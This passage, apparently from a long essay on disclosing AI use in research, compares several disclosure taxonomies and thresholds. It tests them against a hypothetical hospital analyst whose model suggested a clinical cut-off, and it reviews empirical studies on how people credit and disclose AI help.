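A more serious objection is that the argument depends on a particular definition of an author. In ordinary speech, an author is whoever wrote the text, and by that standard the model is at least part-author of two sections. Journals also require authors to be accountable, because they need a person who will deal with questions after publication. That is a good reason to keep models off the byline, and it fits Schnell's distinction between contributing to a work and being its author, but it doesn't make the model's contribution any smaller.

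Xexéo argues that ruling out AI authorship leaves open the harder question of how to describe AI contributions that fall short of authorship but are far too important to ignore. Acknowledgements serve this purpose for human contributors, but they suit AI models less well. ICMJE advises editors to require the corresponding author to obtain written permission from everyone acknowledged, because readers may take an acknowledgement as an endorsement of the findings. Naming a model implies no such endorsement, although ICMJE does want authors to report AI writing assistance in the acknowledgements.

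Contributorship has a similar difficulty. Rennie's scheme assigned each piece of work to a person who took responsibility for it. If a model does the piece, a person still has to take responsibility for it, and readers need to know who. The World Data System, an international research data body, asks in its consultation response *AI Disclosure in Research* (2026) that a disclosure state which author used the AI. This adds nothing to a report with one signatory, but on a paper with eight authors it may be the only way to find the person who saw the model's original answer.

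### Five ways to describe what the AI did

The simplest way to describe AI use is a badge, such as an icon for "AI-assisted". The World Conference on Research Integrity paper compares badges with other approaches and notes that a single badge can't show what the AI did or how many tools were involved. Free-form statements can include these details, but they vary so much that readers struggle to compare them. IBM's AI Attribution Toolkit produces a consistent statement, though for only one tool at a time. Most recent proposals use a fixed list of tasks, often with room for a description.

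STM, the trade association of scientific, technical and medical publishers, designed the nine classes in its *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025) to help publishers write their own policies. Four classes concern text and sources: improving the language, drafting, translating the manuscript and suggesting references. One covers illustrations and another covers charts of real data. Two more cover tidying the presentation of data and code without changing their substance. The last class, AI-generated content passed off as original research data, is useful in a policy that prohibits it, but authors are unlikely to declare it.

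STM's nine classes cover only the preparation of a manuscript, so they exclude the use of a model to gather or analyse data. A publisher that asked only about these classes on its disclosure form would learn about an AI-drawn picture of ancient farmers, an example close to STM's own, but might never learn that AI had done the analysis.

The AID (Artificial Intelligence Disclosure) Framework, published in 2024 by the Canadian librarian Kari Weaver, covers more of the research process. Authors name the tool and describe under headings what it did. The headings in Xexéo's summary include conceptualization, methodology, information collection, data analysis, interpretation, visualization, review and editing, and translation. Several of these resemble CRediT roles. The headings make statements comparable, while the descriptions can include details the headings don't cover. Writing the descriptions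 takes effort, and two authors who used AI in the same way may still describe it quite differently.

Yana Suchikova, Natalia Tsybuliak and colleagues introduced GAIDeT, the Generative AI Delegation Taxonomy, in 2025. Authors use it to state which tasks they delegated to an AI, so every entry starts with a person. In the standard wording, authors also accept full responsibility for the manuscript.

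*Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure in Research* (Seghers, Weaver and Perkins, 2026) reproduced a published GAIDeT statement for a conference audience to judge. The statement lists the tasks delegated to AI: optimising less than 10% of the code, proofreading and editing 25% of the manuscript, translating questionnaires and reformatting some sentences. It names two tools and includes the authors' confirmation that they verified the suggestions. This is far more informative than "AI was used", but the percentages are hard to interpret. The 25% could mean that the model changed a quarter of the sentences, or that the authors pasted in a quarter of the text and accepted a few commas. The statement also gets GAIDeT's name wrong, calling it an "Education Taxonomy", which suggests that at least some authors fill in these declarations without much thought.

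Xexéo's faceted model, from April 2026, replaces the list of tasks with several scales that authors apply to a whole document, a section or even a paragraph. The core version has three:

- Form, from no change (F0) to restructuring the whole argument (F4);
- Generation, from fully human-written (G0) to a multi-step AI process (G5);
- Evaluation, from no review (E0) to independent or multi-stage checking (E4).

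Three optional scales record why the author used AI (Intent), who directed the process (Control) and whether anyone could reconstruct it (Traceability). The scales are separate because a passage can be high on one and low on another. For example, an expert may have checked every line of a paragraph that a model wrote in full.

People will probably struggle to apply the scales consistently, since even Xexéo, who devised them, did. He warns that authors who can't tell neighbouring levels apart will produce false precision, and his own paper is an example. He rates its traceability as T2 (prompts or excerpts are available) in one place and T3 (full logs are available) in another. He also rates it E3, which he defines as human review of the entire text, but justifies this by describing a review of its structure and main claims.

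The fifth scheme is a list of 18 research tasks that Weaver and colleagues proposed in July 2026. The tasks include generating ideas and hypotheses, searching and summarising the literature, designing a study, collecting, creating and cleaning data, writing code, doing quantitative and qualitative analysis, making charts and images, drafting, translating and editing. The list leaves out project management and funding applications because using AI for them is unlikely to affect what an article reports.

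| Scheme | What it covers | How authors show the extent of AI use | Whether it records human checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| STM's nine classes | Preparing a manuscript | No scale | No |
| AID Framework | Research and writing | In their own words | Only if authors mention it |
| GAIDeT | Tasks handed to AI | No required measure; some authors add percentages | General statement of responsibility |
| Faceted model | How a text came about | Levels on each scale | Yes, on a five-level scale |
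| 18 research tasks | Research and writing | No scale | Not in the list; the consultation asks about it separately |

The schemes also divide the same work differently. STM's translation class covers only the author's own manuscript, so using a model to translate foreign studies for the analyst would not count. The 18 tasks include "translation", which could cover both. AID has a heading for interpretation, but neither STM's classes nor the 18 tasks do. Its omission from the 18 is odd because Weaver and colleagues want the eventual standard to cover every task that might influence results, interpretation or reporting. However, they plan to define each task, and a broad definition of data analysis could fill part of the gap.

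All five schemes are hard to apply to AI agents, which can carry out a series of steps without a person directing each one. *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure in Research* (Weaver, Perkins and Seghers, 2026) describes systems in which a supervising agent assigns work to specialist agents, so that naming one chatbot is no longer enough. Suppose the analyst had asked such a system to review the evidence on the screening test. It might have found 60 studies, dropped 20 and summarised the rest. She could truthfully tick "literature summarization" without knowing that the system had also chosen which studies to include.

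### The consultation behind the 18 tasks

The 18 tasks are part of an attempt to replace these competing schemes with one standard. The World Conferences on Research Integrity Foundation is running it with the International Science Council, COPE, STM and the Global Young Academy. The core team includes people behind several of the existing schemes: Weaver for AID, Tsybuliak for GAIDeT, and Kiera McNeice, who helped to write STM's classification. Their involvement should make them less likely to produce another competing scheme, but it also means that they are judging their own work. The paper for the first round, which Weaver co-wrote, makes fair criticisms of badges and free-form statements, but it is noticeably less critical of the family of schemes that includes AID and GAIDeT.

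The first round, from December 2025 to February 2026, covered what a standard should look like. Many participants wanted consistent categories of research tasks, with some room for free description. About 100 people then discussed thresholds and accountability at the Vancouver conference in May. The second round, which opened in July, covered the 18 tasks, where disclosures should go, whether authors should have to make null declarations and how they should report their checks. It closed on 16 October, according to STM's *AI disclosure in research* (2026).

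The organisers originally planned to publish the "Vancouver Standard" in December 2026. By July they had postponed it, and Weaver, Seghers and colleagues (2026), in *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure*, expected to refine a draft between late 2026 and early 2027. STM told its members they would see a draft by the end of 2026. There was no sign of a public draft by early December, so the 18 tasks remain a proposal that the team may change.

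The standard will apply only to peer-reviewed research articles at first, because the organisers thought agreement on those would be hard enough. The hospital's analyst would not have to follow it unless she turned her report into an article. It may still influence her, since other professions often have no standard as detailed to copy.

### The hospital report under two schemes

Suppose she does submit the report to a journal. STM's classes and the 18 tasks would sort her six uses of AI as follows.

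| Use of the model | STM's nine classes | The 18 research tasks |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Listed options | None | Idea generation |
| (b) Summarised 40 studies | Drafting, if the summaries appear in the article; otherwise none | Literature summarization |
| (c) Drafted two sections | Drafting | Drafting |
| (d) Corrected grammar | Improving the language | Editing or rewriting |
| (e) Criticised the draft | None | None; editing is the nearest |
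| (f) Proposed the cut-off | None | Quantitative data analysis, if the model calculated it; otherwise unclear |

The schemes agree about the two drafted sections and little else. STM has no class for the cut-off because choosing it was part of the research, which falls outside the limits STM set for itself. A full and honest declaration under the nine classes could therefore mention the grammar but omit the cut-off, on which patients' treatment depends.

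That limit can be awkward, as it is for the 40 summaries. STM counts a machine summary as drafting if it goes into the manuscript, but not if the author used it to do the research. If the analyst read the summaries, formed a view of the evidence and wrote her own account, the model would have influenced her conclusions more than if she had pasted one summary into the background section. Yet only the pasted summary would fall within one of STM's classes.

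A model asked to correct a writer's grammar may rewrite a paragraph. The writer would report this as drafting under STM's scheme, which separates significant rewriting from light correction, but as editing under the 18-task scheme, which groups editing with rewriting. A reader who saw only "editing" could not tell whether the model had moved a comma or reversed a claim.

Neither scheme has a good place for criticism of the draft. "Editing or rewriting" suggests that the model changed the text, but the analyst may have rewritten it herself in response to the model's criticism. The 18 tasks include "auditing", but only of code and data. The omission is surprising because CRediT's review and editing role has included critical review and commentary since 2015. A human colleague who criticized the draft could have claimed that role.

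Some authors who use AI to review their drafts disclose it. Seghers and colleagues quote a paper whose authors had a model carry out a "synthetic peer review" of their draft to find errors and omissions, and used the feedback in their final revision. These authors could easily report this in their own words, but on a form with 18 boxes they would have had to choose a misleading one or leave the review out.

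The 18 tasks include a category for the cut-off only if the model did some calculation. The model may instead have read the studies, weighed missed cases against needless procedures and suggested a number, which is a judgement about what the evidence means and what the hospital should do. The 18 tasks have no heading for interpretation or recommendations, and "idea generation" would understate the contribution by grouping it with the list of options.

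Only the extended form of Xexéo's model could describe both uses. The analyst typed the recommendation herself, so the core scales would give that sentence something like F0 (no AI changes to the wording), G0 (human-written) and E3 (fully reviewed). It would look like one of the least AI-dependent sentences in the report. The extended form's Intent scale corrects this because its top level, I4, covers conceptual support and the development of arguments. A journal that required only the core scales, to save authors effort, would lose that information.

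### Why a list of tasks is not a threshold

The proposals separate classifying AI use from deciding what to disclose. Weaver and colleagues state that their 18 tasks only classify AI use. What authors must disclose would depend on a separate test of whether AI substantively shaped or replaced human judgement. STM likewise leaves each publisher to decide whether a use is allowed, whether authors must disclose it to editors and whether they must also disclose it to readers. A publisher could decide differently for each class of use.

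A list of AI uses can't settle what to disclose, because uses with the same name vary in importance. If the analyst had a model summarise two papers for a paragraph of history, hardly anyone would need to know. The hospital has good reason to ask about the summaries of the 40 studies, which support the recommendation, yet both uses are "literature summarization". Even grammar correction, which seems the safest category, can change a claim, as Abdulhai and colleagues found with student essays.

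Publishers can apply one rule to a whole class, as STM's 2023 guidelines do for two of the nine classes. They recommend no disclosure for language improvement and a ban on presenting AI output as original data. The ban works well because every case in that class is bad. The rule on language improvement is less reliable because it depends on the author noticing when a change goes beyond correction.

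The choice of categories can still influence what people disclose. Weaver and colleagues leave out project management and explain why they think it rarely matters. They also leave out criticism and recommendations but give no reason, so this may be an oversight. An analyst filling in the form won't know whether an omission was deliberate. If she finds boxes for grammar and translation but none for the model's advice on her conclusions, she may reasonably assume that she doesn't need to disclose that advice.

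## Tests for when an AI contribution is substantial enough to disclose

Most people who have proposed a disclosure threshold would have professionals report substantial uses of AI and let them leave out trivial ones, but they disagree about what makes a use substantial. Lingard, Driessen and Oswald (2025), in *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure*, interviewed 18 journal editors, most of them in health professions education. All of the editors wanted authors to disclose substantial use, but they defined it differently. Some drew the line at "intellectual" work, and one described the boundary as "a very gray line".

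A test might be based on how much of the text AI wrote, whether the signatory could have done the work alone, or whether AI changed the content. It might also be based on whether the model made a judgement normally left to an expert, or on what a colleague in the field would need to know.

### Counting the AI text

The simplest test sets a limit, such as 10% of the words, and requires disclosure when AI wrote more than that. Suppose the two drafted sections make up 2,000 words of a 10,000-word hospital report. The analyst would have to disclose the drafting but not the cut-off, which is a single number in a sentence she typed herself. The 40 summaries would count only if she pasted them in.

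People want a number for AI contribution because authors would know where they stood and editors could treat everyone alike. *Against mandatory prompt disclosure in AI-assisted scholarship* (Earp, Schüklenk and colleagues, 2026) describes an academic who published several articles on seemingly unrelated topics. A typical acknowledgement said that ChatGPT had partially generated the article and that he had edited it. A percentage would answer the complaint of Kendall, an earlier critic quoted in the paper, that readers of such a statement can't tell whether 1% or 100% of the article came from the model.

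But it isn't clear what the percentage should measure. A grammar checker may review every sentence but change only forty words. An analyst may replace all the wording in a page drafted by a model but keep its argument. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, points out that "linguistic editing" can mean adopting one suggested word or revising most of a manuscript. Few writers could work out the proportion afterwards anyway. Hosseini and colleagues argue that tracking every tool's effect on every sentence is impractical, and that researchers never did it for dictionaries.

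In their consultation, Weaver and colleagues decided against a numerical threshold for a similar reason. They found no single or clear way to calculate what proportion of a study's outcomes AI had influenced. However, they invited people to suggest numerical criteria, so the idea may return. Any fixed limit would also be easy to get around. If the limit were 10%, an analyst at 11% could get below it by rewording a paragraph, without changing what the model had contributed.

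### A formula for human contribution

There is a more sophisticated way to put a number on the human share. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, use information theory, in which an improbable text carries more information than a predictable one. Let x be what the person gives the model and y the text that comes back. The human contribution, φ, is:

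φ = I(x; y) / I(y), where I(x; y) = I(y) − I(y | x)

Here I(y) = −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability that the model would produce the text y with no input from the person. I(y | x) = −log p(y | x) is the information left unexplained once the model has the person's input x. So φ is the share of the information in the output that the person's input accounts for. It is high when someone gives the model a finished poem to polish, because the result is highly predictable from the input, and low when they give it only a title.

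Xie and colleagues took 2,000 examples each of paper abstracts, news articles, patent abstracts and poems. They had models polish the originals, or write new versions from a summary, a title or (except for the poems) a subject. φ fell as the input shrank. People then compared 1,500 pairs of outputs and judged which contained more human contribution. Their judgements matched the formula's ranking in 95.93% of cases, but every pair differed by more than 0.1 on the scale, so the comparison did not test pairs with closer scores. Among real chatbot conversations, the researchers scored one editing request at 92.86% human and one creative writing request at 16.14%.

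The formula gives odd results for the cut-off. Suppose scores on the screening test run from 1 to 16, and without any input the model would be equally likely to name each of them. Using logarithms to base 2, the answer "9" carries −log₂(1/16) = 4 bits of information. The analyst now pastes in patient data and asks for the best cut-off. With the data, the model answers "9" half the time, which leaves −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit unexplained. Then:

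φ = (4 − 1) / 4 = 0.75

This measure credits the analyst with 75% of a number she had no idea of before she asked, because it counts the data she supplied as her contribution. If the model picked the same number from the data every time, φ would rise to 100%, so she would get more credit the more reliably the model did the analysis.

Suppose the whole report's 10,000 words carry an average of 4 bits each, or 40,000 bits in total. If the analyst had written everything except the cut-off, and the model had filled in that number without using the rest of the text, the model would have supplied only 4 bits. The analyst's contribution would be (40,000 − 4) / 40,000, or 99.99%. The two drafted sections would carry about 8,000 bits, 2,000 times as much as the cut-off.

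For patients, though, the cut-off matters more than the two drafted sections. If the right cut-off was 7, a cut-off of 9 sends home everyone who scores 8 or 9, including some who are ill. Someone could completely rewrite both sections without changing any patient's treatment. Xie and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They warn against equating informational contribution with creativity or originality, and note that a person may contribute a good deal by selecting and editing what the model produces. The formula may be useful in disputes over who supplied the material for a text, but a disclosure threshold based on it would not require disclosure of the cut-off.

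### Could the analyst have done it alone?

Replaceability is the degree to which the writer could have produced the same or similar work without AI. Under this test, the analyst discloses whatever she could not have done herself. She can correct her own grammar and write her own sections, so she would not disclose AI help with either. She would disclose its help with the cut-off only if she didn't know enough statistics to have worked it out herself.

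Requiring disclosure only when someone couldn't have done the work without AI addresses concerns about credit well but concerns about reliability poorly. An expert who accepts a model's number without looking at it would have nothing to disclose, because she could have calculated it herself, while a less skilled colleague would have to disclose the same number even after spending three days checking it with a statistician.

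"Could have" is also hard to define, because it depends on how much time the analyst had. Given a month, she could have read and summarised all 40 studies. If the report was due on Friday, she might have read only ten without the model. Fang and colleagues note that readers have no reliable way to assess replaceability unless someone tells them, so only the analyst can apply this test, and she has the most to gain from overrating her own abilities.

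### Did AI affect the content?

In 2025 David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini, who write on research ethics, proposed that disclosure should be mandatory only when AI use is both intentional and substantial. Price (2025), in *Disclosing Artificial Intelligence Use in Scientific Research and Publication*, reproduces the abstract of their paper, which defines both terms. Use is intentional when someone employs AI directly "with a specific goal or purpose in mind". It is substantial when it produces evidence, analysis or discussion that supports or elaborates on the conclusions, or when it directly affects the content of the research or publication. They give three criteria for recognising substantial use, and meeting any one of them is enough. The researcher used AI to:

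- make decisions that directly affect the results;
- generate content, data or images;
- analyse content, data or images.

The cut-off counts as a decision that affects the results, no matter who typed it. The summaries and drafted sections count as generated content at any length.

Resnik and Hosseini also have categories for optional and unnecessary disclosure. OwnYourAI's *Disclosing artificial intelligence use in scientific research and publication*, a software vendor's summary of their paper, lists examples of all three categories. It is a secondary source, but its wording on grammar matches a phrase that Hosseini and colleagues quote from the original.

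| Disclosure | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|
| Mandatory | Forming hypotheses; designing experiments; drafting, summarising or translating text; extracting data from the literature; interpreting data |
| Optional | Editing for grammar, spelling or organisation; finding references; suggesting a title or structure; giving feedback on existing ideas, text or code |
| Unnecessary | Suggesting a clearer word in an existing sentence; AI built into a machine such as a genome sequencer; organising a project's files |

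The examples and the criteria don't always agree. Disclosing feedback is optional according to the examples but mandatory under the criteria, because a model that criticises a draft is analysing content. The list of options is also hard to classify, because it resembles both forming hypotheses (mandatory) and brainstorming a paper's structure (optional).

Using AI to correct grammar can be classified by what the analyst asked for or by what the model changed. Hosseini and colleagues go by the request, on the grounds that a model asked to improve grammar will do only that. But the student essays showed that models can change more than the grammar, and a correction that reverses a claim affects the content whatever the analyst intended.

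The requirement that use be intentional excludes AI that works in the background. Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, observe that AI is now part of search engines, scholarly indexes, word processors and laboratory equipment. If a search engine's AI ranking buried an important study of the screening test, the hospital would be just as badly informed as if a chatbot had left it out. The better argument for the requirement is the practical one that an analyst can't report AI she never noticed.

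AI agents make it harder to judge whether a use of AI is "intentional". An analyst who has an agent review the evidence has chosen to use it, but she hasn't chosen each thing it does, such as dropping 20 studies. Resnik and colleagues, who now refer to "substantial and deliberate uses", would still have her disclose the agent's precise contributions and anything relevant to a substantive difference it might have made. That seems right, because she deliberately handed those decisions to the agent.

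### Did the model make a judgement?

In July 2026 the consultation team proposed a broader threshold than Resnik and Hosseini's. Authors would disclose AI use that "substantively shapes or replaces human judgement", or that has some other substantive influence on the research or how they report it. To decide what counts as substantive, they would ask whether a peer in their discipline would reasonably need to know about the AI, either to understand how they did the work or to judge whether it is reliable and valid. Weaver and colleagues want authors to consider three things in particular:

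- whether AI made or influenced decisions that expert researchers would normally make, even if a person later verified the result;
- how far AI affected the meaning, interpretation or results, either during the research or in the text, figures and code;
- whether repeated uses add up to something substantive, although each seems minor.

Spellchecking, grammar correction, polishing and formatting would generally be exempt when they don't change the meaning. The threshold is a minimum, and authors who are unsure should disclose.

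The cut-off easily meets this threshold because choosing it is an expert's decision. The summaries probably meet it too, since deciding which findings matter is part of reviewing evidence. A drafted section might not. If the model turned the analyst's notes into accurate prose, she made nearly all the decisions about the content, even though the model produced many of the words.

Checking a model's number later doesn't remove the need to disclose it, even though an analyst who has checked it could reasonably feel that it is now hers. People check a proposal differently from how they answer an open question. Given a 9, she is likely to ask only whether 9 is defensible. Both 9 and 7 may be, so she may accept the 9 even though she would have chosen 7 if she had started from the data. An exemption for checked output would also leave each author to decide privately how much checking was enough.

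Her case is strongest if she settled on a method before asking the model, then calculated the cut-off from patient data and published the calculation. The model's suggestion then contributed no more than a lucky guess would have. But calculating a cut-off requires deciding how many needless procedures are worth accepting to catch one more illness. If she took that trade-off from the model, her calculation would not be independent of the model, and she should disclose that even if her arithmetic is correct.

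A rule based on judgement can give a different result from one based on automation. University of Rochester's *Guidelines for Transparency of GenAI Use in Research* (2026) has researchers choose a disclosure strategy partly by how far AI automated a task, as judged by the principal investigator, and includes sentence-level writing among its examples at the minimal level. This works when the most automated tasks are also the most important. In the hospital report, the model could have formatted all the references unaided, but nobody would worry about that. The cut-off it suggested mattered more, yet might have been one suggestion in a long conversation that the analyst led.

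### When small uses add up

Neither Resnik and Hosseini's abstract nor the examples of their rule cover minor uses of AI that add up. Such uses might matter in the hospital report. Suppose the model's list of options omits keeping the current procedure. Its criticism of the draft then persuades the analyst to cut a paragraph of caveats as repetitive, and its grammar corrections change "may reduce" to "reduces" in two places. She could defend each change, but together they make the case for buying the test stronger than she would have made it, and she may never have decided to strengthen it.

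Weaver and colleagues don't explain how to add up minor uses of AI, and it is hard to see how they could, since the analyst would have to remember dozens of small exchanges and notice that they pointed the same way. Counting them would not help, because on this view minor uses that cancel out or concern unrelated matters need no disclosure. She could instead compare her first outline with the finished report to see whether the argument had changed. If it had, and she couldn't explain why from the evidence, the change would be worth a sentence of disclosure.

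### What would a peer need to know?

The idea of a disciplinary peer came from the first round of the consultation. Weaver and colleagues report general agreement that a disclosure should let a reviewer or reader from the field assess whether AI had affected the work's reliability. The July version added the peer's need to understand how the authors did the research, which could justify disclosure even when the result is sound.

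*Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a medical review, similarly recommends telling patients about AI when it meaningfully influences their diagnosis or treatment, or introduces uncertainties "a reasonable patient would consider important". Unlike a percentage, such standards adapt to circumstances. Weaver and colleagues give the example of language editing, which may be routine in most fields but substantive in philosophy, where the argument can depend on exact wording.

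This flexibility means the analyst has to imagine someone else's needs. Real peers differ, as Lingard and colleagues found with their editors. One editor had noticed that authors rarely disclose using AI as a mock peer reviewer and wondered whether journals wanted to know about it. The model's criticism of the hospital report raises the same question. Lingard is also helping to draft the consultation's standard, so the drafters know how little agreement there is.

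The hospital report raises a further problem because its main reader isn't a peer. Another analyst might accept an AI-proposed cut-off without concern because she gets her own the same way, and she would know how to test it, but a hospital manager doesn't know how. Outside journals, it makes more sense to ask what a reasonable client would need to know, which would sometimes lead to more disclosure.

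*Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence* proposes that authors tell editors about all their AI use, and tell readers in proportion to the risk, defined as the likelihood that AI influenced the scientific material. That would make the threshold somewhat less important, but risk usually also includes how serious the harm could be. A model that checked the arithmetic behind a clinical cut-off might be very unlikely to have changed it, but a single mistake there could harm many patients. Earp and colleagues would require every manuscript to carry a declaration about AI, with details when the use bears on whether the results are valid or reproducible.

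### An experiment with readers and writers

Fang and colleagues tested how ordinary people decide whether AI help needs to be disclosed. They analysed answers from 727 US adults recruited online in August 2025. Each participant read one short description of someone using AI to help write a text for evaluation (such as a job application), learning or entertainment. Participants imagined being either the writer or a reader, then answered yes or no to whether disclosure was necessary.

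The descriptions also varied in four ways, each of which could be high or low:

- replaceability, or whether the writer could have produced similar work without AI;
- effort, or how much time and work the writer put in;
- intentionality, or whether the writer had a clear plan and steered the AI towards it;
- directness, or whether the writer used much of the AI's text with few changes.

The researchers reported their results as changes in the odds of a "yes". If 75% of people say yes, the odds are 3 to 1, and halving them gives 1.5 to 1, or 60%. The figures below are their coefficients converted into multipliers, so 0.5 means half the odds. The figures for writers combine the effect for readers with the estimated difference between the two groups.

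| Change from low to high | Readers' odds of "yes" | Writers' odds of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Replaceability | × 0.47 | × 0.73 |
| Effort | × 0.95 | × 0.79 |
| Intentionality | × 0.29 | × 1.36 |
| Directness | × 2.56 | × 2.27 |

Readers cared most about whether the writer or the AI was in control. Their odds of wanting disclosure fell by 71% when the writer had a plan and directed the AI. The odds more than doubled for both groups when the writer used AI text directly. Neither the amount of effort nor the purpose of the text had a significant effect, though the result for effort surprised the researchers.

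Intentionality was the only factor on which readers and writers differed significantly, and that difference is solid. Fang and colleagues also conclude that steering the AI makes writers feel more need to disclose, but a rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that this increase could easily be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that steering matters a great deal to readers and has little clear effect on writers.

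Averaged over all the versions Fang and colleagues tested, writers' odds of thinking disclosure necessary were roughly half of readers', which is a large difference. The paper also reports that writers' odds were 79.7% lower, but in its statistical model that figure applies when all four factors are low. If the writer steers the AI and the other three factors stay low, writers' odds are only about 5% below readers'.

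The paper's appendix swaps the wording for high and low replaceability. The mistake is probably only in the appendix. If the researchers also swapped the labels in their data, however, the finding would be reversed, and people would want more disclosure from writers who could have managed alone.

The experiment uses "intentional" differently from Resnik and Hosseini's rule. Under their rule, an analyst who asks a chatbot for a cut-off has used AI intentionally because she did so on purpose, and that counts towards disclosure. In the experiment, she would score low on intentionality because she had no number in mind and followed the model's suggestion. Both approaches favour disclosing the cut-off, but a policy that simply required authors to disclose "intentional use" could mislead anyone who took the word in the experiment's sense.

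The experiment can't establish where the threshold should be, because people may want information they don't need or fail to ask for information they do need. But the analyst based the cut-off on its finding that the gap between readers and writers was widest when the AI took the lead.

### The tests side by side

The table applies each test to the hospital report. The consultation's threshold draws on the last three columns together.

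| Use of the model | Amount of AI text | Replaceability | Effect on content (Resnik and Hosseini) | Delegated judgement | What a peer needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Listed options | No | If she would have missed one that mattered | Unclear | If she looked no further than the list | If the list shaped the choice |
| (b) Summarised 40 studies | Only if pasted in | No, given enough time | Yes | Yes, if the model chose which findings mattered | Yes |
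| (c) Drafted two sections | Yes | No | Yes | Only if the model added or chose claims | Only if the drafting affected the substance |
| (d) Corrected grammar | Depends on how one counts | No | Optional | No | No, unless the meaning moved |
| (e) Criticised the draft | No | If she would have missed the point | Optional by the examples, mandatory by the criteria | If she deferred to it | Peers disagree |
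| (f) Proposed the cut-off | No | Only if she lacked the skill | Yes | Yes, even if she checked it | Yes |

The amount-of-text test conflicts most sharply with all the tests to its right. An analyst who followed a 10% rule would disclose the drafted sections but not the cut-off. If the AI only put her notes into prose in those sections, she would comply fully with the rule while disclosing the less important use and omitting the more important one.

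Resnik and Hosseini's rule and the consultation's threshold agree about the cut-off but can give different results for those same sections. Generating content is enough to require disclosure under Resnik and Hosseini's rule, while the consultation's threshold depends on whether the drafting affected the meaning. An author who wants to avoid trouble can disclose the drafting anyway, since neither proposal forbids reporting more than the minimum.

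The replaceability and delegated judgement tests conflict whenever the signatory is skilled. The better the analyst, the less she would have to disclose under the first test, but under the second her skill makes no difference if she let the model decide. The hospital cares whether she used that skill on this particular number.

With the options and the criticism, even a careful analyst could apply the same test twice and get different answers. Whether she must disclose them depends on how she reasoned after reading the model's reply. She has to judge whether she would have thought of the winning option anyway, and whether she accepted a criticism on its merits or only because it sounded convincing.

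## Brainstorming, drafting and editing as hard cases

People already have habits for acknowledging ideas, drafts and corrections from colleagues. Few reports thank the person who spotted a misspelt word, but a colleague who worked out the hospital's cut-off would expect to be named. So a natural way to handle AI help is to ask what the analyst would say about the same help from a colleague, and then whether anything about the model justifies saying more or less.

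*Which Contributions Deserve Credit?* (He, Houde and Weisz, 2025) made this comparison with 155 employees of a large technology company. Participants imagined writing something at work with help from either an AI system or a colleague, and chose how to divide the authorship for each kind of help. A score of −3 means sole authorship for the participant, −2 an acknowledgement for the helper, −1 secondary authorship for the helper, 0 equal authorship, and +3 sole authorship for the helper.

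| Kind of help | AI | Colleague | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting spelling and grammar | −2.74 | −2.15 | Yes |
| Revising tone and style | −1.83 | −1.45 | Yes |
| Giving ideas or feedback on request | −1.64 | −1.54 | No |
| Elaborating on existing ideas | −1.17 | −0.69 | Yes |
| Adding new ideas | −1.03 | −0.79 | No |
| Turning notes into prose | −0.04 | 0.17 | No |
| Writing the whole text | 2.05 | 2.70 | Yes |

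The AI got less credit than a colleague for almost every kind of help, and the gap was largest for spelling and grammar. For new ideas, requested feedback and turning notes into prose, the gap could easily be due to chance. Participants treated the AI most like a colleague when its help could change what a report concludes, except when it elaborated on ideas.

These scores measure credit, and someone might give a model no credit but still want to know it was used. People also don't always acknowledge AI help as they would a person's. He and colleagues describe an earlier study by Draxler and colleagues in which people wrote postcards to a friend with help. Participants were less likely to declare an AI's involvement than another person's, even though they didn't consider themselves authors of the AI's text.

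### Brainstorming

Brainstorming leaves no AI text in the report, and the analyst decides which ideas to use, so people usually assume there is little to disclose. Resnik and Hosseini's rule, for example, makes it optional to report that a model suggested a structure. That is reasonable unless the model's answer changes which ideas the analyst considers afterwards. Participants in He and colleagues' survey didn't have to consider this effect, because they were told to assume that every contribution ended up in the final text.

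An early answer can pull later judgements towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports a randomised experiment that fits this pattern, in which 2,004 participants viewed mock search results about publicly debated issues, with or without an AI summary. Those who saw a summary reported attitudes, intentions and policy views closer to its position. Placing the summary at the top of the page rather than in the middle increased its effect on attitudes, but not on intentions or policy views. An analyst who spends weeks on the evidence may be harder to influence than someone glancing at a search page, but she may also build her analysis on the model's first answer.

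Real conversations suggest that a model is likely to influence the details of a task more than its overall goal. In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) analysed 638 conversations between people and commercial chatbots. They used a model to split each task into small requirements, such as a rest stop after lunch in a travel plan, and to trace who had introduced or prompted each one. The chatbots did only 11–26% of the work of shaping goals, but their share rose as the goals became more specific. In data analysis, they eventually introduced more requirements than the users did. The analyst could truthfully say that she had set the question while the model had settled most of the details, such as the cut-off.

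The way she asks also affects how much the assistant contributes. Kim and colleagues simulated conversations in which models played both the user and the assistant. The assistant introduced 31% of the requirements in ordinary conversations, 51% when the user asked open questions, and 70% when the user gave only vague directions.

Suppose two analysts, Ruth and Omar, are advising a hospital and each end up with the same five options. Ruth wrote down four and then asked a model what she had missed. Omar asked the model for a list and worked from that. If Ruth's list is missing an option, both she and the model overlooked it, whereas Omar relied on the model alone. He should tell the hospital that a model supplied the options. Ruth needs to mention the model only if the hospital is about to choose the option it added.

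Working in Ruth's order takes little effort. She should keep her first list, because *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) reports that people misremember what they created with AI and what they created without it.

Doshi and Hauser found in 2024 that AI made people's ideas more alike, but newer results are mixed. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people who worked with a model that asked them questions produced more diverse ideas than a model generating ideas in one go. Their ideas were also more diverse after the conversation than before it. A model that offered suggestions made ideas less diverse in the first experiment, but not in a second one about new products. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) found no loss of diversity when the AI's contributions came from deliberately varied personas, though the study was too small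 to be conclusive.

So ideas don't have to end up alike. But these studies measure how much ideas differ from one another, and a hospital choosing among five options needs the best one to be included, however varied the five are.

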